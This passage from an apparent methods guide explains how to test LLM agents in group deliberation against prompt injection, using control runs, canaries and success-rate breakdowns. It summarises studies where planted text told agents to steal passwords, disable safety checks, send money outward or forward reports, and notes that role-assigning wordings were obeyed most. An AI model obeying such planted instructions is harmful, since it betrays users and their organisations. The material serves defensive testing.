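Here J is the average effect that a small change in h has on the numbers in the final layer, norm rescales the result, and W is the model's table for turning final-layer numbers into token scores. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J. Ni and Zou measured how often the bridge ranked among the top 100 tokens in a set of layers chosen beforehand, then subtracted the rate for an unrelated control, such as another country. A score of 1 would mean that the bridge always made the top 100 and the control never did.

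The table gives the results for agents that gave in. For the second pair of columns, the researchers hid each agent's first answer from it.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Bridge score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Bridge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

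In three of the four models, agents that had just said the equivalent of "Rome" still represented the equivalent of "Spain". This bridge appeared even in Llama when the first answer was hidden, so the model was not just reading "Spain" back from the "Madrid" it had written earlier.

However, Ni and Zou warn that finding a premise represented in an agent doesn't show that the agent believes it. The question mentions the church, so a model may compute "Spain" whenever it reads the question, regardless of what it then concludes. To test whether the premise still affected the answer, they artificially strengthened the bridge in agents that had given in. This restored the original answer in up to 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated bridge. It had no such effect in Gemma or Llama. These tests were exploratory, and for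 the larger Qwen model the margins of error around 19% and 9% meet.

A low score is even harder to interpret. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a given answer, the bridge almost vanished in three models, though the order gave them no reason to change their minds. The scores also depend on the cut-off. If the bridge has to be in the top 10 instead of the top 100, the score for Qwen3.5-4B falls to 0.12 and the others fall to zero. The method works only with open models and with questions that have a middle step that can be named, which a vote on a supplier doesn't have.

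Hiding Qwen3.5-4B's first answer from it raised the rate at which it gave in from 8% to 89%, while Llama gave in less often. In any deliberation, then, whether the debate program shows agents their own earlier votes can matter more than the injected text, so the tester has to keep this setting the same in every run. For the same reason, a question put to agent 1 before it opens the report should stay out of its later context.

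### An explicit belief state

Another way to make opinions traceable is to store them outside the model. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, built a program that keeps a running log-odds value for each agent and tells the agent what stance to express. When a message arrives, one model extracts its arguments and labels each as for or against the proposition. The program gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1, sets aside near-duplicates, and adds up the rest:

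L = sum of p × ln(1 + s × w) over all arguments kept, and S = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−L)) − 1

In this formula, p is +1 for an argument in favour and −1 for one against, s is the argument's strength, and w is a weight the researcher sets. The weight is called anchoring for arguments the agent started with and uptake for later ones. L is the log-odds, and S converts it to a stance between −1 and +1.

For example, an agent starts with two arguments for the supplier, each of strength 0.8, and an anchoring weight of 0.5. Each argument adds ln(1.4), or 0.34, so L is 0.67 and the stance is +0.32. A peer then reports a failed fire inspection, which the program scores at 0.9. With an uptake of 1, the report subtracts ln(1.9), or 0.64, and the stance falls to +0.02. With an uptake of 0.2, it subtracts only 0.17 and the stance falls to +0.25. A reader of the log can see which claim moved the agent and by how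 much.

The log's accuracy depends on how well the program extracts claims. In a check on 100 single arguments with known directions, it found at least one claim in 97 and gave the strongest claim the correct direction in 94 of those (96.9%). The strengths assigned by a language model had almost no correlation with human ratings of argument quality (0.09), while a classifier trained on similar data reached a correlation of 0.72. The arguments in this check were short and clean, so accuracy could well be lower on long debate messages. The program looks for reasons, so it would probably record the false claim about a fire inspection but might find nothing to record in a bare order to vote "reject".

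Yang and colleagues state that the stance does not reveal what the underlying model believes. Their program computes the stance by a rule the researcher chose and then imposes it on the model, so an agent that changes its stance is mostly following the rule. A tester can use the system to audit a deliberation built on top of it, but not to measure how an ordinary agent, such as agent 1, responds to an injection, because installing the system would replace the process the tester wants to observe.

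One of its findings does apply to ordinary agents. Yang and colleagues used arguments that real people had received in online discussions and compared two settings of the weights for each person. In 36% of 2,441 cases, they found two settings that produced the same final stance even though the stances had differed by at least 0.2 along the way. A tester who asks for private opinions only at the end could miss such differences, so it is worth asking in every round.

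### Actions

A tool call counts as the attacker's action if it uses the function the attacker wanted and includes the details that matter to the attacker. In the supplier example, the call must use the objection tool and name this supplier. An objection to a different supplier does not count, and neither does a message in which agent 1 claims to have filed an objection.

Some attacks need several steps, and the tester should score partial and full completion separately. If a passage asked agent 1 to look up the supplier's bank details and send them to an outside address, looking them up would be partial completion and sending them would be full. Counting both as successes exaggerates the damage, while counting only full completion misses agents that started the attack but didn't finish it. Attempts that failed because of a malformed call should also be scored separately, since they reflect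 the agent's skill with tools. Agents 2 to 5 have no objection tool, so their action score is missing, not zero. Including them in the denominator would make the group look five times as resistant as it is.

### Automatic checks and model judges

A tester can score an agent's actions by writing code that inspects the environment or by having a language model read the record of the run. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did both in *INFUSE*. They gave 19 models tasks such as fixing bugs and setting up software through a command line in an isolated environment, and planted instructions in the files and program output the agents would encounter. The 56 attacks ranged from stealing passwords to disabling safety checks. Automatic checks looked for traces such as a modified file or a request to the attacker's address, while a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the agent's reasoning and commands.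 In 26,220 runs without defences, the attacks' average success rate was 15.4% by the automatic checks and 19.6% by the language model's judgements.

Part of the gap arises because the two methods defined success differently. Nguyen and colleagues told the judge to mark an agent as compromised if it followed the planted instruction even partially, whereas the checks counted only a finished result. They read 50 runs on which the two methods disagreed. When only the judge marked the agent as compromised, the main reason was that the agent had adopted the attacker's goal or begun to act on it without producing the trace. The main reason when only the checks did so was that the agent had written a file or contacted a server for its own task, and this happened to match the pattern.

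The difference between the averages also hides disagreements that cancel out. In a larger collection that includes runs with defences, the judge alone reported success in 3,367 runs, the checks alone in 1,022, both in 5,206 and neither in 31,030. These counts cover 40,625 of the collection's 41,824 runs. For some models, the checks gave higher scores than the judge. GPT-5.4 scored 12.6% with the judge and 19.6% with the checks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.2% and 11.4%. Coincidental matches could explain this, as could compromises that the judge missed.

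Three people labelled 219 runs, chosen to include many hard cases, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They found that the agent had complied in 60 runs, and the judge missed 24 of these. They also disagreed with about three in ten of its "compromised" verdicts. A majority vote of three judges from different companies found 95% of the compromises, and 93% of its "compromised" verdicts were correct. Because the single judge also missed compromises, its higher average is not simply an overcount, and the true rate may lie outside the range of 15.4% to 19.6%.

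In the supplier example, an automatic check is better for votes and objections, because each has a fixed form and a definite place in the records. A judge is useful for the free text, for instance to find runs in which agent 1 says it will file an objection but never does. The tester should report the judge's verdicts separately, using a rubric that distinguishes between mentioning the order, intending to follow it and following it.

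### When vote, belief and action disagree

Votes, beliefs and actions can diverge for ordinary reasons. A vote has only two values here, so an agent's opinion can change considerably without changing its vote. Votes are also public, and an agent may side with the majority while still representing the premise of its earlier answer, as many of Ni and Zou's agents did.

An agent can also carry out an order without changing its opinion. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's task, which it completed in 94% of attacked runs. Such an agent could file the objection as a routine task and then vote to approve the supplier.

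An agent can also change its opinion without changing its actions, because it has no occasion or no tool to act on the new opinion. Even when it does act, the size of the change in opinion is a poor guide to the size of the change in behaviour. Jeong and colleagues persuaded agents of claims unrelated to their next task, then observed them doing that task. In web research, the agents took 56% longer and visited 16% more sites than in the baseline, but those more open to persuasion did not reliably show larger changes in behaviour. Most of this evidence comes from one small model, GPT-4.1-nano.

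In a single run of the supplier example, the tester privately asks agent 1 how likely it is that approving the supplier is the right decision, once before the agent opens the report and once in each round.

| Point in the run | Public vote | Private probability for "approve" | Log-odds | Objection on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | None yet | 0.80 | 1.39 | No |
| Round 1 | Approve | 0.55 | 0.20 | Yes |
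| Round 2 | Approve | 0.58 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Round 3 | Approve | 0.60 | 0.41 | Yes |

The other four agents also vote "approve" throughout, and the supplier wins five to nil.

Agent 1 resisted the attack, judging by its votes. The tester can conclude that the attacker did not get the vote or the group decision it wanted in this run, but not that the passage had no influence. Agent 1's private probability was 0.55, so a slightly stronger attack might have changed its vote.

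The private answers show that agent 1 became much less sure of the supplier after it opened the report, and that the discussion restored little of its confidence. The passage may not have caused the drop, because the report also contains genuine inspection results, and a few mediocre ones could have had the same effect. Measuring the effect of the passage requires runs with the same report but without the passage.

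The objection is the clearest sign of the attack, because the passage contained an instruction to file one and the company never requested it. Agent 1 might have objected on its own because of something in the inspection results, and a run without the passage would show how often that happens. If the objection quotes the passage's canary reference number, there is much stronger evidence that the passage led to it. The tester records the objection as a completed action, even though Agent 1 voted for the supplier three times. The company's purchasing department may then put the purchase on hold.

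## Setting up control runs

To find out whether the injected passage made agent 1 less sure of the supplier, the tester needs control runs, which repeat the attacked run with the passage removed or replaced. If nothing else changes, the tester can attribute any difference in the results to that removal or replacement. Each kind of control tests a different alternative explanation, so most experiments need more than one.

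### Votes that move without an attack

Agents often change their answers in ordinary debates. In *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026), two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, debated 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model, chosen at random, answered first, and the second looked for flaws in that answer. If the two agreed, the debate ended. Otherwise, the first model could defend or revise its answer, and the second could reply once more.

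The models agreed at once on 93% of the easiest questions, which were about statistical associations. They disagreed on about a quarter of the hardest, which asked what would have happened in different circumstances, and the first speaker conceded in most of these disputes. Only 148 debates ended without agreement. Debate raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 from 78.0% to 87.5% and that of Qwen3 from 84.2% to 89.4%. In 577 cases, the first speaker started with a wrong answer and reported more than 90% confidence, but ended with the right answer. If someone had planted text in favour of the right answers, many of these changes would have looked like the effect of that text.

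Both models were also more likely to change their answers when their opponent reported higher confidence. But Vamosi did not test how often the first speaker would have changed its answer if simply asked again, so the study cannot show how many of the changes came from the opponent's arguments.

Choi and colleagues, whose comparison of voting and debate appears earlier, also tracked the average accuracy of individual agents from round to round. With five Qwen2.5-7B agents, accuracy on common-sense questions rose only from 82.3% in round 1 to 83.4% in round 5. They describe the averages as essentially flat, in line with their idealised model, but accuracy on formal logic fell by almost nine points, from 49.4% to 40.5%, without any attack.

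A steady average can also hide changes that cancel out. In one test, Choi and colleagues locked each agent's answer for the rest of the debate once it was correct. After five rounds, the group's accuracy on formal logic was 68%, compared with 50% in the ordinary debate. Some of this gain is luck, since an agent that answers afresh each round needs to be right only once, but the gain still suggests that agents in ordinary debates abandon many correct answers.

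The table lists the main controls and the rival explanation that each one tests.

| Control | What changes from the attacked run | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No injection (clean run) | The passage is absent | The agent would have voted this way anyway |
| Placebo text | Neutral text of the same length, format and position replaces the passage | Any extra text would have had this effect |
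| Lone reflection | The agent answers just as many times but sees only its own messages | Repeated thinking changed the vote, not the peers |
| Mirrored injection | The passage pushes for the opposite option | The agent reacts to signs of tampering, or tends towards one option whatever the text demands |
| Legitimate influence | A user's instruction or sound evidence replaces the passage | An agent that seems robust ignores everything |

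### Clean runs and placebo text

In a clean run of the supplier example, agent 1 has the same inspection report without the injected passage. This shows how often it votes "reject" because of the genuine results, the discussion or chance. The clean report is also shorter, so a difference in votes could come from the extra text rather than the directive in it. In the simulated jury described earlier, a single harmless line tripled the number of vote changes. A placebo run therefore replaces the injected passage with text of the same length that contains no directive.

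*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading an unmatched control can be. The experiment used sets of social media posts in which each post was true, but the selection and order suggested a conclusion that the posts did not establish. In one set about the 2014 siege of a Sydney café, a count of 13 people appeared near reports of hostages, and the agent concluded that there were 13 hostages. Twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65% of 1,090 such rumours.

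Hu and colleagues looked for a sign that would distinguish these attacks from harmless text. They tried response dispersion, which measures how much the posts in a set differ in their individual effects on an agent's belief. When they compared attacks with plain factual snippets averaging 46 characters, a randomly chosen attack had the higher dispersion 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. They then took randomly selected facts and had the same software write them up as posts of about 250 characters, the same length as those in the attacks. The figure fell to between 42% and 55%, where 50% means no difference. What had looked like a sign of manipulation was mostly a result of how the posts were written and how long they were. (The longer control was not a pure placebo, because the software still steered the posts towards an unsupported conclusion.)

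For the supplier example, the tester writes a placebo for each of the 20 passages. Each placebo has the same length and layout as its passage and a similar reference number, but it asks for nothing and expresses no opinion of the supplier. It could be a note on how the inspectors archive their reports. Five of the passages claim to come from the purchasing department. If their placebos keep the department's name, the comparison measures the effect of the instruction alone; otherwise, it measures the combined effect of the instruction and the forged authority.

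A placebo about the supplier may count as evidence, while one on an unrelated subject may look out of place and make the agent suspicious. The tester can check for these problems by writing two quite different placebos for the same passage. If agent 1's vote depends on which one it reads, at least one is not neutral.

### Reflection without peers

A clean run still includes the discussion, so it doesn't show whether agents change their votes because of their peers or because they have had more chances to think. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), agents based on six models played Korean citizens and debated policy questions, such as whether environmental protection should put tougher penalties or voluntary efforts first. Each agent had a profile that gave its age, sex, region, education and occupation, along with a short biography.

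The researchers set up a debate among six agents, three on each side of the question. Each agent spoke once per round, in random order, for three rounds. Before the debate and after each round, they privately surveyed every agent on which side it chose and kept the answers out of the conversation. They then ran two controls. In the "sealed monologue", the same agents spoke as often as before but saw only their own earlier statements. In the other, the agents answered the survey question three more times without any discussion.

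Depending on the model, between 41% and 50% of agents changed sides in debates, and between 39% and 44% did so alone, in monologues. Asking the question again changed 5% to 30% of answers. The final split of opinion was also nearly the same with or without peers. On whether the environment or economic growth should come first, GPT-6-sol rooms that began evenly split ended with an average of 5.7 of the six agents favouring the environment, in both debates and monologues. These rooms do not fit Choi and colleagues' idealised model, in which average belief does not drift.

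The averages miss some peer influence, however, because a debate may push one room towards an option and another away from it. To detect this, Jang and colleagues ran the monologues twice and compared the results room by room. The number of agents on a given side differed more between a debate and a monologue than between the two monologues. The excess averaged 0.2 to 0.6 agents per room and was clearly above zero for five of the six models. For GPT-6-sol, it reached 1.2 agents on the question about penalties, the only one on which that model's simulated citizens were closely divided at the start.

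Jang and colleagues repeated the comparison using a real deliberative poll, in which a representative panel of citizens studies an issue, discusses it and answers surveys along the way. In 2017, a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For each model, they created 498 agents from survey records of real respondents and gave them short summaries of both sides' arguments. The agents then either debated in groups of six or reflected alone. The table shows the share in favour of resuming construction at the end, counting only agents that chose a side. It also shows the share whose final answer differed from the one they gave after reading the summaries.

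| Model | For resuming, after debate | For resuming, after reflection | Changed answer in debate | Changed answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 44.2% | 45.8% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-6-luna | 45.0% | 47.6% | 34% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.1% | 47.8% | 26% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 30.6% | 27.9% | 28% | 18% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 36.9% | 45.6% | 32% | 31% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 43.0% | 48.6% | 35% | 27% |

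Support in the real panel hardly changed during its discussions, going from 59.3% to 59.2%. All six models ended with a majority against, with or without debate. Debating with peers made the most difference to Claude-Haiku-5.5, whose final support was almost nine points lower after debate than after reflection.

Reading the transcripts would not have shown how little the peers mattered. Two other models scored the policy debates for quality of reasoning and for how much the speakers responded to one another. In GPT-6-sol rooms where no agent changed sides, the agents responded to earlier points at least as much as in rooms where 47% did. Reasoning in the monologues scored at least as high as in the debates. A lively exchange of arguments is therefore poor evidence that the agents influenced one another.

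These agents played characters and discussed matters of opinion, with the models' extended reasoning switched off, so the supplier agents may behave differently. The tester can find out by having agent 1 read the report and vote three times on its own, with the passage in half of the runs. Then:

effect of discussion = vote shift in the group − vote shift alone

If the passage moved agent 1's votes by 28 points when the agent was alone and by 20 in the group, the discussion would have reduced the effect by 8 points.

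### A passage that pushes the other way

Agent 1 might vote "reject" after reading the passage without obeying it. A strange order in an inspection report could make the whole report look unreliable, and a cautious agent might reject the supplier for that reason. A mirrored injection can reveal this, unlike a placebo, which contains nothing suspicious. It has the same wording as the original injection, except that it demands a vote to "approve" and a formal endorsement instead of an objection. If it also makes agent 1 more likely to reject the supplier, the agent is probably reacting to the tampering.

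The mirrored passage also helps testers avoid mistaking a model's own leanings for an attacker's influence. In the experiments by Jang and colleagues, GPT-6-luna rooms in which all six agents started on one side of a childcare question ended with all six on the other. An attacker who wanted that outcome would have seemed to control the group completely. A clean run would show this drift, but not how hard it is to push the group the other way. Influence can also be stronger in one direction than the other, as it was with the comments on a political recall, so testing only one direction may over- or underestimate how easily a group can be swayed in general.

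### Legitimate influence

If agent 1 votes the same way in attacked and clean runs, it may have good judgement, or it may largely ignore the report. To find out which, the tester gives the agent something that ought to change its vote.

In the control that uses sound evidence, the tester adds inspection results that show serious delivery problems and match the delivery record in the company's brief, so the agent has good reason to believe them. In the control that uses a legitimate instruction, the brief tells the agents to reject any supplier with more than a set number of late deliveries, and the report shows that this supplier exceeds the limit. If agent 1 still approves the supplier at the same rate, its resistance to the injection is not evidence of good judgement.

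Jang and colleagues found that agents can discount even ordinary arguments because of where they come from. They showed agents from the nuclear poll an argument against their current position and varied only its label. GPT-6-sol agents changed sides in 74.5% of cases when the argument had no label, 33.5% when it was attributed to an expert, 18.1% when it was attributed to another participant, and 92.6% when it was presented as their own previous statement. All six models changed sides less often when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no label. If an injection reaches agents 2 to 5 through agent 1's messages and has little effect, they may have recognised the manipulation, or they may just give little weight to other participants.

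The models that Hu and colleagues tested had the opposite problem of accepting conclusions that the evidence did not support. In artificial scenarios where the posts did establish the conclusion, three models accepted it at least 96% of the time.

A defence can seem to work by making an agent reluctant to accept anything. Hu and colleagues tested one that warns the agent when no single post directly supports the suggested conclusion and lets it answer "uncertain". This raised accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points, with any answer that did not accept a rumour counted as correct. However, 158 of the 238 claims were rumours, so an agent that accepted nothing would have scored 66%. With the defence, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% on the version of the test with fictional names and lower on the version with real names. The rate at which agents still accept the 80 true claims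 is therefore much more informative than overall accuracy.

### Deleting or transplanting a passage

The control runs described so far assume that the tester knows which passage is the injection. After a real incident, an investigator may have only the documents and a surprising verdict. To help test whether a suspected passage contributed to the verdict, the investigator can compare the effect of deleting it with the effect of deleting a random passage. Without the random deletion, the investigator could not tell whether deleting any passage would have weakened support for the verdict.

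Hu and colleagues applied this test to 223 of their misleading sets of posts, using six open models. They measured belief as the log-odds that the model would call the rumour true. To find a suspect, they showed the model each post on its own and picked the one that raised its belief the most. They then removed that post from the full set, and in a separate run removed a randomly chosen one instead:

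effect of the suspected post = log-odds without the suspected post − log-odds without a random post

The average was −2.73, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.30 to −2.26. With a difference of this size, a model that gave the rumour a probability of 0.90 after the random deletion would give it about 0.37 after the targeted one. The verdict changed from true to false in 15.5% of the sets after the targeted deletion and in 4.8% after the random one. Both percentages include sets whose rumour the model had not rated true before any deletion, so the rates among rumours it had rated true must be higher. The sets were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had selected them for their success against another model.

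The researchers also moved each suspected post into ordinary news reports about the same event. This changed belief by only +0.08 on average, with an interval from −0.04 to +0.20, so the posts evidently needed the surrounding story to have a consistent effect. An explicit order may depend less on its surroundings. The tester in the supplier example can check this by moving the passage into a report on a different supplier. If agent 1 then rejects that supplier more often too, the passage works without the details of the original report.

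Neither test shows that an influence was improper. Deleting the one post that proves a true claim would also lower belief in that claim, perhaps by more. An investigator who finds that a passage caused a verdict must still judge whether the agent was right to rely on it.

### Calculating the vote shift

To calculate the vote shift, the tester pairs each attacked run with a control run of the same case. For pair i, let Aᵢ be 1 if the agent's final vote in the attacked run is for the attacker's option, and 0 if it is not. Let Cᵢ be the same score for the control run. With n pairs:

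vote shift = [(A₁ − C₁) + (A₂ − C₂) + … + (Aₙ − Cₙ)] ÷ n

This is the mean difference between matched runs, which equals the share of such votes in the attacked runs minus the share in the control runs. The same calculation gives the stance shift when applied to private probabilities, and the change in the rate of objections when applied to objections filed.

In the supplier example, agent 1's final votes are as follows.

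| Runs | Share of "reject" votes |
|---|---|
| Attacked | 50% |
| Placebo | 33% |
| Clean | 30% |

The total vote shift is 50 − 30 = 20 percentage points. The directive accounts for 50 − 33 = 17 of these points, and the presence of extra text accounts for the other 33 − 30 = 3. A tester who looked only at the attacked runs would report that the attack succeeded half the time, even though agent 1 rejects the supplier in 30% of runs without any attack.

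The 3-point difference could easily be chance unless the tester has made many runs. The 17-point difference is only as reliable as the placebo, because it includes the effect of any unintended difference between the placebo and the passage. It also helps to report the clean rate alongside the shift, because the clean rate limits how large the shift can be. Here agent 1 rejected the supplier in 30% of clean runs, so an attack could add at most 70 points. If the clean rate were 90%, even a perfect attack could add only 10.

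Mirrored runs can divide the 17 points further. Suppose agent 1 votes "reject" in 20% of runs with the passage that demands approval. Let b be the placebo rate of 33%, d the effect of obeying the order, and s any reaction that both passages provoke, such as suspicion. If agent 1 obeys equally readily in both directions, then:

b + d + s = 50 and b − d + s = 20

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2d = 30, so d is 15 points and s is 2. Most of the effect is then obedience. This result assumes equal readiness, which may well be false for a model that leans towards one option.

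The vote shift is also a net figure. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs of runs, agent 1 votes "reject" only in the attacked run in 26 pairs, only in the clean run in 6, and votes the same way in both runs in the other 68. The difference is again 20 points. Two clean runs of the same case would sometimes disagree too, so the passage may not have changed exactly 26 votes. Repeating the clean runs shows how often they disagree with each other.

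### Keeping matched runs alike

The question, brief and inspection report should be identical in matched runs, except for the injected passage or its replacement. Matched runs should also use the same version of each model. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so it is safer to alternate attacked and control runs than to finish one set before starting the other.

Speaking order matters because an early answer may influence later ones. Vamosi suggests this is one reason DeepSeek-R1 remained less accurate than Qwen3 after debate, even though the two nearly always ended in agreement. The supplier agents all vote at the same time, but the program still has to present the other agents' messages in some order, which should be the same in both runs.

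The settings include the number of rounds, any limit on message length and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. They also include what each agent is told about its earlier position. When Jang and colleagues added one line to each agent's first prompt stating the side it had chosen in the survey, the share of agents that changed sides fell from 40–49% to 0–15%. An attack tested only on agents with such a reminder might seem harmless.

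Control runs also have to offer the same answer options as the runs they are compared with. Hu and colleagues tested a defence that added both a warning and the option to answer "uncertain", so either could have caused the improvement. Adding "uncertain" to the baseline runs would have separated the two effects.

The method of reading votes from the agents' messages must also stay the same, and it must be accurate. Choi and colleagues scored the same mathematics test with two programs for extracting final answers. With a program from earlier research, debate reached 75% and voting without debate 67%. With their own program, which relied on agents putting the final answer in a fixed format, debate reached 89% and voting without debate 94%, which reversed the conclusion about which method was better. Injections add to the risk of such errors. If agent 1 writes that it will ignore a request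 to vote "reject", a program that only searches for that word might record the wrong vote.

Matching the settings does not make runs identical. Jang and colleagues found that 5% to 30% of answers changed when they asked again at a temperature of zero, where a model should in principle give the same answer each time.

The other agents' messages in rounds 2 and 3 should normally be free to differ between runs. Agents 2 to 5 may respond to something the passage made agent 1 say, and their replies may then influence agent 1, which is part of the attack's effect. To measure only the passage's direct effect on agent 1, a tester can record the other agents' messages from a clean run and replay them in both the attacked run and its control. The replayed messages may not quite fit what agent 1 has just said, so the tester should report these runs separately from the live discussions.

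## Separating injections that were ignored from those acted on

Control runs measure the average effect of an injected passage. To find out why the attack failed in a particular run, the tester also needs a log of everything that entered the agent's context and every tool call the agent made.

### Six ways an attack can fail

If an attacked run of the supplier example ends with no objection on file, there are six possible reasons.

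| Outcome | Evidence in the log |
|---|---|
| The agent never opened the source | It made no call to the tool that returns the report |
| The agent finished before reaching the text | It read earlier material, then gave its final answer without asking for the part that contains the passage |
| The program cut off the text | The tool returned the passage, but the model's input lacks some or all of it |
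| The agent read the text without visible effect | The whole passage is in the model's input, but the agent neither mentioned it nor tried to file an objection |
| The agent recognised the order and refused | The passage is in the model's input, and the agent's messages or written reasoning reject the order |
| The agent attempted the action and failed | It called the objection tool for this supplier, but no objection appeared in the records |

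The tester has to save the exact input to the model, not just a log of what each tool returned, because the program may shorten a long result before the model receives it. If the canary, the unique string in the passage, comes first and the program cuts off the rest, the passage will seem to have been delivered even though the agent never received the order. Putting the canary at the end avoids this error.

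The table covers only the objection. Any effect on agent 1's vote has to be measured separately, against control runs.

The hardest outcomes to tell apart are reading without visible effect and refusal, because an agent can reject an order without writing anything about it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* distinguishes principled rejection, in which the agent identifies the order as illegitimate, from incidental bypass, in which the order is so unrelated to the task that the agent never takes it up. In the paper's example of rejection, Claude Haiku 4.5 ran an audit, received a planted order to change someone's permissions, and replied, "The audit is complete. No immediate action is required." It never mentioned the order, so this could equally be a bypass.

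The difference matters because an agent that overlooks an out-of-place order may obey one that fits its task. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini followed an order to forward a financial report that the user had asked it to find and summarise. It never followed an order to secretly copy an outsider into a thank-you email. The study did not vary the fit between order and task on its own, so other differences between the two cases may explain the result. A tester who suspects bypass can repeat the run with an order closer to the user's task.

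Recognising an injection does not always lead to refusal, either. In Fisher's trials, described earlier, qwen3.5 often identified an order as an injection and then obeyed it. The tester should therefore record recognition and action separately.

It also helps to know that agents act at all on text planted where the injection goes. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents (2026)* used ten AgentDojo tasks that require the agent to read a record written by someone else. In one, the user asks the agent to refund a friend who overpaid for dinner, and the planted text is in the subject line of the friend's payment. AgentDojo's standard attack, a request to send money to an outside account, worded as if it came from the user, failed on every model. Every model acted most often on requests worded as if they came from the other person, such as one to send the refund to the friend's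 sister. It is therefore unlikely that AgentDojo's attack failed because the agents never read the records.

### Splitting the success rate into three

For an attack to succeed, the passage has to reach the agent, the agent has to attempt the action, and the attempt has to work. The share of attacked runs with a completed action is the product of three rates:

completed actions = P(delivered) × P(attempt | delivered) × P(completed | attempt)

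The vertical bar means "given", so the middle term is the share of delivered runs in which the agent makes an attempt.

Suppose the tester makes 200 attacked runs of the supplier example with a model called model A as agent 1. The passage reaches agent 1 in 190 runs. It tries to file the objection in 76 of these and succeeds in 72. Then:

190/200 × 76/190 × 72/76 = 95% × 40% × 94.7% = 36%

The other 128 runs contain all six kinds of failure. Agent 1 never opened the report in 7 runs, stopped after the first page in 2, and received a shortened version without the passage in 1. In 114 runs it read the passage but made no attempt to follow it; it refused in writing in 41 of these and showed no reaction in 73. In the last 4 runs, it tried and failed. The tester can report 41 as the minimum number of refusals, because the agent may have refused silently in some of the 73.

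The middle rate, 40%, is the best of the three measures of how readily model A obeys the passage. Suppose an update to the model halves the overall rate to 18%. Agent 1 might now open the report less often, so that the passage reaches it in only 95 of the 200 runs, or it might read the passage as often as before but obey it only 20% of the time. The attack success rate is the same in both cases, but the model has become more resistant only in the second.

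If the passage never reaches the agent, the attempt rate is missing, not zero, because the agent had no opportunity to obey. Only attempts made after delivery count, so an objection that agent 1 raises before reading the passage is excluded. Some later objections may have other causes, so the tester should report the objection rate in clean runs next to the 40%.

Runs in which the agent reaches the text can also differ from the rest. For example, agent 1 might open the report mainly when it already doubts the supplier, and so be more likely to object. The tester can avoid this by putting the report directly into agent 1's context (forced delivery). Forced delivery also helps when comparing two models, A and B, if B uses tools less reliably.

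### Text in later tool results

The same calculation helps explain why attacks on GPT-4o-mini in the injection-depth study succeeded less often when the planted text was in a later tool result. The study used 20 office tasks, such as checking a calendar or deleting old files, each designed around a sequence of three tools. An attack counted as a success if the agent put the attacker's address or other target into a tool call, so these successes are attempts in the sense used here. None of the 20 control trials without planted text contained such a call.

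Agents often answered before calling every tool. When the user asked about the week's meetings, the agent checked the calendar and answered, so it never received text planted in the second tool, a contact list. Raising the limit from five turns to seven made no difference for text planted in later tools, because the agents were stopping on their own.

| Tool result containing the text | Trials that reached it, of 20 | Trials that followed it | Success rate | Share followed once reached |
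|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Most of the fall in the success rate between the first and second positions comes from agents never reaching the text. If agents had still followed two thirds of the texts they reached, the success rate at the second position would have been 7/20 × 2/3, or 23%, so unreached texts alone would account for 37 of the 40 points. This figure depends somewhat on the order of calculation, because the rates multiply. Lowering the share followed first and the share reached second gives 31 points.

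For the whole drop from the first position to the third, the two orders give 37 and 16 of the 50 points, so the cause is much less certain. The study suggests that an agent may be harder to divert after it has read two harmless results, but notes that tasks with more steps may differ in other ways. The seven trials at the third position, two of them successful, are too few to show that the share followed really declined. The fourth and fifth positions add five trials in which the agent reached the text, none of them successful.

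A further test varied the wording at the first position. GPT-4o-mini reached the text in 18 or 19 of 20 trials with every wording, but it followed a plain request in 5 trials, an urgent official-sounding order in 12, and a text that assigned it a new role in 15. Delivery hardly changed, so the differences arose after the agent had received the text. No wording differed significantly from the official-sounding order, though the plain request came close (p = 0.054).

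The injection had a success rate of zero against Claude Haiku 4.5 at every position. At the first position, Haiku called no tools in 9 of 20 trials, and in the other 11 it called at least one but did not follow the planted text. The study claims that this zero would "collapse" toward GPT-4o-mini's 60% if Haiku had to use its tools in every task. Its data do not support that, because even if the injection had succeeded in all nine trials without tool calls, the rate would have been 45%.

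The study assumed that an agent that made at least three tool calls had received the injected text in the third tool's result. But an agent may call one tool three times, or call the tools out of order, as happened in one of the successful attacks. Searching the model's input for a canary is more reliable.

### Following a canary from stage to stage

In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) used canaries to find where attacks stop along the kill chain, the series of steps an attack must complete. In the main two-agent set-up, one agent reads a web page and writes a summary to shared memory, and a second agent reads the summary and emails a report. The planted text is an instruction to send an extra report to the attacker's address. Wang names four stages, and a program records whether the canary appears at each: in a tool result (exposed), in the summary written to memory (persisted), in what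 the second agent reads (relayed), and in an outgoing tool call (executed).

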